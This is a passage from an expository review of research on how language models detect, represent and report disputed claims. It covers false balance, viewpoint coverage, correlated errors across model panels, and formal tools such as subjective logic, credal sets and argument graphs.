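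False balance means presenting views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a commentator who thought it was reasonable to conclude that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but also fine for others to keep questioning it. Stating the grounds for each position would have shown that they were not equally credible, since nobody had produced any proof that he was born elsewhere.

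False consensus is the opposite error. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered that this was strongly recommended, although some of the documents it had retrieved described exceptions such as severe allergies. The error is mild because the exceptions affect few people. Telling a user that economists agree about the minimum wage would be a serious error.

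### Noticing that findings conflict

If one paper reports that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reports that the drug lowers it, both may be right, because the experiments may have used different doses, tissues or time points. A model has to work out which findings are comparable before it can tell whether they conflict.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested this with an invented puzzle. Twelve laboratories repeat some of one another's experiments under the same conditions, but a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. Let x be 0 for an intact record and 1 for a reversed one. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, their records are either both intact or both reversed:

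x_A ⊕ x_B = 0

Here ⊕ gives 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones, so opposite reports would mean x_A ⊕ x_B = 1. Each case had 24 constraints that could not all hold at once. One solution satisfied 23 of them, another satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21. The table shows how often each model found the best solution in 48 cases.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
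| Scientific prose, expected biology favours the rival | 65% | 27% |
| Scientific prose, expected biology favours neither | 77% | 79% |
| Rival favoured, with a request to formalize the evidence | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

Claude chose the rival solution in 71% of cases when that solution fitted expected biology better, and in 2% when neither solution had that advantage. Adding one sentence about the experiments' design brought Claude's score almost back to its level on the bare constraints, so Claude could do the logic but often failed to work out which reports belonged together. The effect of biological expectations on GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance.

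Doubting a surprising result is often good scientific judgment, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always more correct. But their prompts allowed for only one faulty relation, and the rival solution broke two constraints. A model that reads real papers this way could report that the literature agrees with the textbook even when some papers don't.

A model also can't detect a conflict if its search returns only one side. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had a system search Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation. With Google, adding the search for the negation improved fact-checking accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. Better negations might have helped more. For example, the system turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due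 to low birth weight" into the claim that 95% is not, which means the same thing.

### Keeping a belief separate from its truth

A model reporting what critics of a policy believe has to keep that separate from whether they are right. James Zou and colleagues tested this by putting 13,000 questions to 24 models in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief ("I believe that…") than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), falsehood reduced accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% in older models. Reports of disputes are mostly about what other people believe, so the second result is more relevant to them.

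The effect of false statements on how well models recognize users' own beliefs also depends heavily on wording. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models 500 true and 500 false statements in prompts such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer is always yes. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones with "believe" and 50 points lower with "vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "seriously doubt".

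The models often answered the wrong question. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of responses checked whether the statement was true. These responses were right on 25% of false statements, compared with 76% for the other responses. For "believe" and similar verbs, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models could evidently do the task once they understood it. However, these were open models answering a rather odd question, and a user who asks it may well want a correction.

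Both studies used statements that are clearly true or false. Neither tested whether a model's own leaning on a contested question distorts how it describes the other side. Still, the success of the simple instruction suggests that, as a precaution, the model should write down who holds each position before it assesses any of them.

### Writing from conflicting sources

Liu and colleagues also measured how models write about documents that disagree. Their software splits a text into single claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it, the two scores are

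conflict share = (claims with D⁺ > 0 and D⁻ > 0) / (all claims)

contradiction ratio = average of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻) over all claims

Lower is better for both. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a sentence that recommends vaccination except for people with severe allergies doesn't conflict with documents about those allergies.

Models are good at finding conflicts between sources when asked. In a set of 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2% of the examples without one. But when three models wrote short reports on 100 disputed topics, about half of their claims conflicted with at least one of the documents provided. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts barely helped. With them, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose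 from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

The scoring may explain part of this. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the software may split the sentence into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. A fair report could then score badly. The contradiction ratio for GPT-5.4 mini was about 0.15. This implies that where documents conflicted, on average fewer than a third of the relevant ones contradicted its claim. Its reports mostly followed the majority of sources.

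The value of following the majority depends on the sources, and ConflictScore gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical agency. Training a model to minimize the score could teach it false balance. The method did help as feedback on a draft. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, telling Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about conflicts in its first answer raised accuracy from 85% to 89%, while a general instruction to weigh the evidence raised it to 87%. But in one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only importing and selling chewing gum, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal.

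### Covering the range of views

On questions of value, such as gun control, researchers can ask people whether an answer represents their view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this with 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and the score is the share of that range which an answer covers:

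coverage = (viewpoints represented in the answer) / (all viewpoints in the window)

Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed position held by 5% would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. It would score 0.66 if each viewpoint were weighted by the size of its group.

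The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41. Satisfying one group per question would score 0.17, and pooling the best answers from all eight models would reach only 0.69. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 they would have scored by satisfying only the largest group on each question. The standard may be too strict, since someone whose view is fairly described alongside five others might still not feel "mostly represented". The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

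An answer can raise its coverage score by adding positions that nobody holds, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures validity, the share of the positions in an answer that people actually hold. Coverage corresponds to recall and validity to precision. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains, so padding is a real risk. Models also misread concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before arguing against it.

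Someone also has to decide which views belong in the window. Under the definition that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition suits topics like gun control, but on factual questions it would count every popular misconception as reasonable, and a model trained for coverage would learn false balance. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an answer explains the grounds for each view or what might settle the dispute, so a bare list of opinions could get full marks.

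### Answers that depend on the user, the website or the date

A model's account of a dispute can depend on who is asking. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), Mundada, Surana and colleagues found that models covered fewer viewpoints on subjective questions once the user had revealed their own. There is some evidence of the opposite on scientific questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism, and none shifted to false balance. One, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often as before. This avoids giving in to the user, but asserting the consensus doesn't explain why scientists agree.

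The same model can also give different answers through different products. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100, on four occasions between October 2025 and February 2026. The claim extended kin selection, the theory of how animals favour their relatives, to entire ethnic groups and treated migration as a genetic loss. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject this claim. The researchers used both the public websites and the APIs, which let other software call a model.

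In the main test in November 2025, the API versions of most models gave scores between 15 and 45, but two fast versions of xAI's Grok gave 70 and 75. All the models rated a basic fact of evolution close to 100 and a refuted theory close to 0, so the high scores didn't come from general errors about biology. On its website, Grok 4 had given scores from 10 to 92 in late October. Two weeks later, with no announced change of version, it consistently gave 70 to 75 there, while its API score stayed near 25. In February, the API for Grok 4.1 Fast still returned 75, but the website returned 0 in 13 of 15 attempts.

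Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 attempts on the Claude website, but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Its successors gave a score of 15 without refusing. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response. A low score with reasons is arguably more useful, because the reader learns that biologists reject the claim and why.

This is one fringe claim, and a difference between 15 and 35 may reflect how a model uses the scale more than what it would tell a user. The swings between 0 and 75 are too large for that explanation, so a test of a model through its API may not match what people see on the website, and last month's result may not hold today.

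### Panels of models

Surveys of experts are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to ask several models, or one model in several roles, and treat their disagreement as a substitute for disagreement among people.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, prompted one base model to act as five moderators of 600 online comments that human raters had already judged for hate speech. Each moderator had a different priority: harm prevention, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Every moderator decided whether to keep or remove each comment and gave reasons. The researchers then sorted the comments by whether the decisions matched and whether the reasons were similar.

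| Decisions | Reasons | Comments | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 118 | 0.35 |
| Agree | Similar | 24 | 0.64 |
| Disagree | Different | 382 | 0.75 |
| Disagree | Similar | 76 | 0.78 |

Wawer and Chudziak argue that moderators who give similar reasons but reach different decisions are probably weighing the same values differently, so a person should decide. If their reasons also differ, they may have understood the comment differently, and more context could help. The distinction is sensible, but the results barely support it, since human disagreement was almost the same in the two groups. Sorting comments this way identified the most disputed third with an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for flagging every comment.

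Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions in one standard set, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The researchers then had the model search for evidence against each unanimous answer and vote again. Most wrong answers remained, but the majority answer changed more often when it had been wrong (14% to 27% of cases across three sets of questions) than when it had been right (3% to 6%). Irrelevant documents had almost no effect, so the content of the evidence mattered.

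A changed vote is a reason to check an answer, but usually not to adopt the new one. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when revision pays for yes-or-no questions. If a model starts with accuracy a, and changes a share b of its wrong answers and a share h of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Revision therefore helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of right answers it makes wrong, where a is the model's starting accuracy. For a model that starts at 90%, that threshold is 9. In one version of the medical test, with a neutral prompt, the model changed 12 of 100 wrong unanimous answers (12%) and about 23 of 646 right ones (3.6%), so adopting the new votes would have lowered accuracy.

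Models on a panel that discusses its answers can abandon correct ones when another member disagrees. The accuracy of five models fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points when another assistant, described as a specialist, disagreed without giving reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17% of its correct answers when the other assistant was described as a specialist, compared with 10% without that label. In a smaller test of newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers selectively enough to avoid losing accuracy.

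### Why models are not independent witnesses

Agreement among witnesses is strong evidence only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20% and the errors are independent, both models accept 4% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.3, they both accept 8.8%.

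Models can make the same errors for many reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same web text, including its mistakes, and sometimes on one another's output. Some questions also have features that mislead any reader. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models' numerical estimates were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It lists shared text, how the questions were constructed and errors in the answer key as possible causes, though an audit suggested that answer-key errors weren't the main cause.

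Adding more models therefore helps less than it seems. For k models with an average error correlation φ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so together they count as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

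Choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the judgments of 15 open models from their hidden states. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but different-family pairs still agreed on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. This small advantage disappeared with another type of probe. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed more often when both were wrong.

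Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett's group gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. The same check would work on a claim about the minimum wage, but it can't detect an error when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

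Disagreement within a panel of model-generated answers can show that a question is hard for models, but it can't measure how many economists accept a claim. If one model plays five economists, their votes reflect how its training text portrays economists. A model with web access could look up a survey of real economists instead.

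## Formal representations of ignorance and conflict

A program that stores one probability per claim would assign 50% to a disputed claim about the minimum wage, the toss of a fair coin, and the result of a village council vote whose minutes are unread. Several formal representations distinguish some of these cases, and research groups have tried them on the output of language models.

### Subjective logic

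Subjective logic dates from the late 1990s. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, replaces the single probability with an "opinion", which has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. In the usual version, r pieces of evidence for a claim and s pieces against it give

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

An opinion also has a base rate a, which is the probability the claim would have without any evidence. The overall probability is

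P = b + au

The table applies these formulas with a base rate of one half. Its last column gives the probability after one more piece of supporting evidence.

| Evidence for / against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | After one more item for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 / 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50% | 50.5% |

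All three probabilities are 50%, but the uncertainty shows how easily each could change. The unread minutes are a case of 0 and 0.

The last row could describe a coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, or a literature in which 50 studies find that minimum-wage rises reduce employment and 50 find that they don't. An uncertainty of 0.02 is reasonable for the coin, because 100 tosses give a fairly precise estimate of its chance of heads. It is misleading for the minimum wage, because the formula treats the studies like tosses, as independent draws from a process with a fixed chance of each result, but each camp may be repeating its own method.

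*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) separates a lack of evidence, called vacuity, from contradictory evidence, called dissonance. Dissonance is high both for a contested claim and for a fair coin tossed many times, because heads and tails count as evidence for and against "the coin lands heads". A program could tell the two cases apart by storing a separate opinion for each camp in a dispute. If each camp's opinion is based on fifty studies for its side and none against, each has a belief of 0.96 in its own side, and the record would show two confident, opposite opinions.

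To use the formulas, someone also has to decide what counts as one piece of evidence. Suppose 22 of the 40 patients in the plant extract trial did better on the extract and 18 did worse. If the whole trial counts as one favourable piece of evidence, the probability that the extract works is 67% and the uncertainty is 0.67. If each patient counts as one piece of evidence, the figures are 55% and 0.05.

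Subjective logic has rules for combining opinions. For independent sources, cumulative fusion amounts to adding up their evidence, so two opinions based on 1 and 1 become one based on 2 and 2. If the two sources are newspapers reporting the same study, the rule counts that study twice. Another rule, discounting, adjusts for trust in a source. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it as

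b = t·bₓ, d = t·dₓ, u = 1 − t + t·uₓ

Here bₓ, dₓ and uₓ are the source's belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and t is the listener's belief that the source is trustworthy. The survey splits 1 − t into distrust and uncertainty about the source, but both have the same effect. If a source has a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, and t is 0.5, the listener ends up with a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.55. Distrusting the source therefore makes the listener more uncertain about the claim, not more inclined to reject it.

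### A test on invented and contradicted content

*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) used subjective logic to find errors in 1,350 answers that three small open models wrote from supplied documents. The method splits each answer into links between pairs of words, such as "fire" and "extinguish", then forms three opinions about each link and fuses them. The first opinion comes from the model's token probabilities across the answer and ten repeat answers, the second from another model that checks the sentence against the document, and the third from whether the repeat answers contradict the sentence.

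The formalism added almost nothing for finding errors. Its fused opinions separated wrong links from right ones with an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.787 for a plain average of the same three signals. For single words, the average was slightly better than fusion.

Subjective logic was more useful for telling kinds of error apart. The average uncertainty of the checking model's opinion was 0.44 when an answer contradicted the document and 0.57 when it contained something the document never mentioned. Fused uncertainty separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the single risk score. The distinction matters to a reviewer, who can resolve a contradiction by rereading the document but has to look elsewhere to check unmentioned content. The information separating the two came entirely from the checking model, which has a "neutral" verdict for unmentioned content.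 Subjective logic preserved this information, while the single score lost about half of it.

The probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.349. Kaman used a base rate of one half, although only 7% of the links were wrong. Two of the three opinions also relied on the same repeat answers, so they weren't independent and the fused uncertainty was probably too low.

### Credal sets

A credal set gives a claim a set of probabilities instead of one. For the fair coin, the set contains only 50%. For the village council vote, it could run from 0% to 100%. An opinion in subjective logic implies a similar range, from b to b + u, because all of the uncertainty could turn out to count for or against the claim. The three cases in the table give ranges of 0% to 100%, 25% to 75%, and 49% to 51%.

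Evidence can fail to settle a question in two ways. One is non-specificity, where the evidence fits several answers without favouring any. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates this with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. If a third of the rolls show a covered face, the chance of a 1 could be anything from zero to a third. The other is conflict, where pieces of evidence point to incompatible answers, as when one witness saw a 3 and another saw a 4.

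In Manchingal's tests of six kinds of image classifier, non-specificity had almost no correlation with the classifier's confidence, while entropy, a measure of spread in a single distribution, correlated strongly with it. Non-specificity therefore measures something that confidence doesn't.

A wide probability range can result from either conflict or ignorance. If some economists give an event a 90% probability and others give it 10%, their combined range is 10% to 90%. One economist who has seen very little evidence might give the same range. To preserve the difference, a program has to keep the individual probabilities, not only the lowest and highest.

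### Credal sets from five versions of a model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built credal sets for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made five versions of each model by training small add-ons called adapters with different settings and different samples of the same data. The usual practice of averaging the versions' probabilities hides whether the versions agree, because five versions that each favor a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability across those answers in the same way.

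Their method keeps the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if

lowest P(answer) > highest P(any other answer)

and otherwise returns every answer that it can't rule out. If answer A has a range of 55% to 70% and B has 20% to 35%, it commits to A. If the ranges are 40% to 70% and 20% to 45%, it returns both. For open-ended questions, the system first groups answers by meaning. It also raises the upper limits to allow for possible answers that it never wrote out.

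On multiple-choice science questions, the systems committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and question set, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. Under the rule, the systems also committed less often when evidence was missing. When the researchers replaced the passage a question was about with the wrong one, the commitment rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%.

Averaging the same five versions did nearly as well on some tests. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the credal method detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.844 on questions about passages, compared with 0.806 for the average. On one multiple-choice set, the average scored slightly higher, at 0.944 to 0.942. The credal rule has the practical advantage of not needing a chosen threshold for when to answer. But someone still has to choose how many versions to train, and adding more can only widen the ranges.

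These ranges measure how much an answer depends on the details of training, not how much experts disagree. All five versions share one underlying model, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that its errors can remain even when every version agrees. If all five assigned 50% to the minimum wage claim, the credal set would contain a single value, as it does for the coin.

### Asking for verification and refutation separately

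In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer might reason with incomplete or inconsistent information. He added two values, "both" and "neither", to ordinary logic's "true" and "false". In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) obtain these four values from a language model by asking it separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. They repeat each request and take the majority answer.

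The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers. One set had expert-level science questions and the other had short factual questions. The table gives average results for the three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick).

| | Science | Short facts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 21% | 23% |
| Refuted only | 38% | 36% |
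| Both | 30% | 31% |
| Neither | 11% | 11% |
| F1 on claims with a definite verdict | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| F1 of a single true-or-false request, all claims | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The F1 scores are averages over true and false claims. The two-request method scored higher, but it gave a definite verdict on only about 59% of science claims and 58% of short factual ones. This comparison favors it because the single-request method had to judge every claim, including those the two-request method skipped. A fairer comparison would ask for a stated confidence in a single request and leave out the least confident 40% of answers.

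Models both verified and refuted the same claim in about 30% of cases, although the questions had settled answers. A result of "both" therefore shows that the model is inconsistent, but does not necessarily mean that people dispute the claim. The rate of "both" also varied widely by developer. On the short factual questions, with one type of prompt, GPT models gave "both" for 59% of claims and almost never gave "neither", while Claude models gave "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%. The rate of "both" was highest for video games and lowest for history, although people probably dispute historical facts at least as much as facts about video games.

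A model can also assign a different value to a disputed claim. GPT-4o gave "neither" for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which Allen and colleagues describe as genuinely contested because low doses protect some patients but can cause bleeding.

The four values are more useful for limiting the damage from a contradiction. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If a database contains "Valium is addictive", then "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" follows. If the database also contains "Valium is not addictive", it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Allen and colleagues use a logic that blocks such inferences. They wrote 28 rules about medicines, some deliberately false, and 200 facts, from which their program derived 712 further statements. GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted with 92 statements, including claims that 25 opioids are not addictive.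 The program could still reason about the rest.

The demonstration used planted errors, so it doesn't show how many real errors the program would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Allen and colleagues also prove that their method preserves the logic's guarantees. But the proof covers the steps from premises to conclusions, so a wrong verdict from the model can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

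### Argument graphs

An argument graph records why people accept or reject a claim, which none of the representations so far does. Each argument is a node, with links to the claims or arguments it supports or attacks. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) have a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it. The model then scores each argument from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula computes the claim's final strength.

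The formula first combines all the supporting arguments, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, into a single number:

S = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

It combines the attacking arguments into A in the same way. If the claim has a starting score v₀, its final strength is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A) if S is at least A,

v₀ − v₀(A − S) if A is greater.

In an example with invented scores, the claim that moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment starts at a neutral 0.5. The supporting argument, that some studies find job losses among teenagers, has a score of 0.8. The attacking argument, that comparisons of neighbouring counties find little effect, also has a score of 0.8. The two cancel out, so the claim stays at 0.5.

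Now suppose the model adds an objection to the attacking argument, that neighbouring counties make a poor comparison, and gives this objection a score of 0.6. The attacking argument's score falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.32) = 0.74.

The final strength alone, like a probability, cannot distinguish a dispute from ignorance. Two opposing arguments of strength 0.8 cancel out to 0.5, and so do two of 0.1 or no arguments at all. The graph shows the difference, so a system that displays only the final number omits that information. The formula also counts repetition as additional support. Three supporting arguments of 0.5 combine to 0.875, even if they are the same argument in different words.

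Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine, 500 of each kind. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models from 2024. In the last column, the starting score is the model's own confidence in the claim.

| | Direct question | Written reasoning first | Graph, neutral start | Graph, model's confidence as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
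| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Argument graphs were about as accurate as ordinary prompting when they started from the model's own confidence. With a neutral start, where the verdict depended only on the arguments, they were 4 to 12 points less accurate than a direct question. Much of the accuracy in the last column therefore seems to come from the starting score. Adding a second layer of arguments didn't reliably help.

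The method's main benefit is that users can correct it. In one example, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed a wrong verdict into the right one. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument in the claim's favour can never lower the claim's final strength. Ordinary prompting has no such guarantee, because the model may respond to an objection in any way. The graph also shows exactly how the verdict follows from the scores, but not why the model gave an argument 0.9.

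### Separating trust in a source from confidence in a claim

A reliable newspaper can print a claim that all the other evidence contradicts. Nikooroo and Engel, in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, therefore give each claim two numbers. Credibility reflects trust in its source and comes from outside the graph. Confidence also takes account of the claims that support or contradict it. A program computes confidence by repeating this update until the values settle:

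confidence = (1 − α) × prior + α × (support − η × contradiction)

The prior comes from credibility. Support and contradiction are weighted sums of the confidence in linked claims. The parameter α sets how much those links matter, and η sets how heavily contradictions count. The program limits values to between 0 and 1. If the links aren't too strong, the values settle at the same point wherever they start.

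Suppose two papers make opposite claims about whether a drug raises the level of a protein. Their priors are 0.9 and 0.8, with α = 0.5 and η = 1. If each claim counts fully against the other, confidence settles at 0.33 and 0.23. The record then describes the conflict fairly, showing two credible sources and low confidence in both claims.

Without the link between them, however, the two claims would have confidences of only 0.45 and 0.40, because the formula halves the prior of any claim that has no links. Low confidence can therefore mean either that a claim is isolated or that it is disputed, and a program has to check the links to find out which.

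Nikooroo and Engel also state that raising priors never lowers confidence in any claim, but this is true only in a graph without contradictions. In the example, raising the second prior from 0.8 to 1 lowers confidence in the first claim from 0.33 to 0.27, as one would want.

After computing confidence, the program looks for "reasoning zones", which are groups of high-confidence claims that don't contradict one another. It applies ordinary logic only within these zones. Nikooroo and Engel outline a test on artificial graphs but report no results, so it is unknown whether the method helps with real, conflicting sources.

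### Scores from the same model

In most of these experiments, the numbers in the formulas came largely from the model being tested. Freedman's group had one model write the arguments and score them. Allen's group asked the same model to verify and to refute. Manchingal's five versions shared one underlying model, and two of Kaman's three opinions came from the answering model's own output.

If a model gives the same false date in all ten attempts and a program counts each attempt as a piece of evidence, subjective logic gives a belief of 0.83, an uncertainty of 0.17 and a 92% probability that the date is correct. The model would probably also confirm the date when asked to check it, fail to refute it, and give a high score to any argument that relied on it.

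Evidence from outside the model would avoid this particular error. The counts could come from separate trials, and the credal set from a survey of economists' own probabilities. Someone would still have to judge which trials are independent and how much weight to give each, and if a language model makes those judgments, its errors can affect the results again.

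## Formats for recording disputed claims outside the model

To supply evidence on a disputed claim from outside the model, someone has to record it where software can find it. Ordinary text is an obvious choice because language models read it well, but a claim's status is easily lost in it, as Belem's group found when models rewrote scientific findings. In *KP:1*, Kompanchenko (2026) argues that a model reading prose has to work out again in every session what the text asserts, how certain each point is and which beliefs have replaced which. Kompanchenko gives no measurements of how much is lost this way.

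An external record has an entry for each claim. An editor can correct that entry without retraining the model, and a reader can see who added it, when, and from what source. Nobody can look up a claim about the minimum wage this way in a model's weights. Researchers can train probes, but Tayebi Arasteh's probes for evidence strength did no better than chance when the rating system changed.

### Objections

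Records must be kept up to date. Some Wikipedia articles still cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction, even though Wikipedia has far more volunteers than a typical scientific database. Vogt (2024) wrote in *Rethinking OWL Expressivity* that turning scientific statements into formal records requires subject experts and ontology engineers, who design the vocabularies, and that language models could not yet do it reliably alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the work may now be easier, but a model that writes the records can also introduce errors.

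Numbers in a record can look more precise than they are. In an example from Kompanchenko's *Knowledge Pack Specification v0.7* (2026), the claim that solar power is getting cheaper for structural reasons has a confidence of 0.95, partly because ten analyses by eight AI models agreed. Since models share many of their errors, those ten analyses may be worth only a few independent ones. Kompanchenko warns elsewhere in the specification that models can be "stably wrong", so developers should check agreement against at least 200 labelled examples before using it as confidence.

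Formats also differ in what makes a claim count as contested. If a single objection is enough, the shape of the Earth is contested. Kompanchenko's format comes close to this, because a claim counts as disputed whenever another active claim contradicts it, though the two claims could still have very different confidence values. The *Epistemic Audit Graph*, an online prototype that seeks feedback from the Wikipedia community, relies on that community's rules instead. Editors consider only reliable sources and give each view "due weight", meaning space in proportion to its support in those sources. Under these rules the shape of the Earth is not contested, but editors can still disagree about how much weight other views are due.

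A model can give a poor answer even from a perfect record, because it still has to turn the record into prose. In Gumus's test, the models often worded findings too strongly even after reading the review.

### Mentioning a claim without asserting it

Many public databases store facts in a format called RDF, as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Salvator Mundi, painted by, Leonardo da Vinci". Adding a triple asserts that it is true. Experts disagree about who painted the *Salvator Mundi*, and some favour Leonardo's pupil Boltraffio. An editor who adds a triple for each man therefore asserts both attributions. If the database also has a rule that every painting has exactly one painter, a standard reasoning program may conclude that Leonardo and Boltraffio were the same person.

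Someone who writes "Martin Kemp attributes the *Salvator Mundi* to Leonardo" reports the art historian's view without asserting that Leonardo painted it. RDF, which represents statements as triples of subject, predicate and object, has several ways to do the same. Reification gives a statement an identifier and describes its three parts separately, without adding the triple itself. A named graph groups one or more triples under a label, and a quoted triple is placed inside another triple. With each method, the editor can record where the claim came from, known as its provenance.

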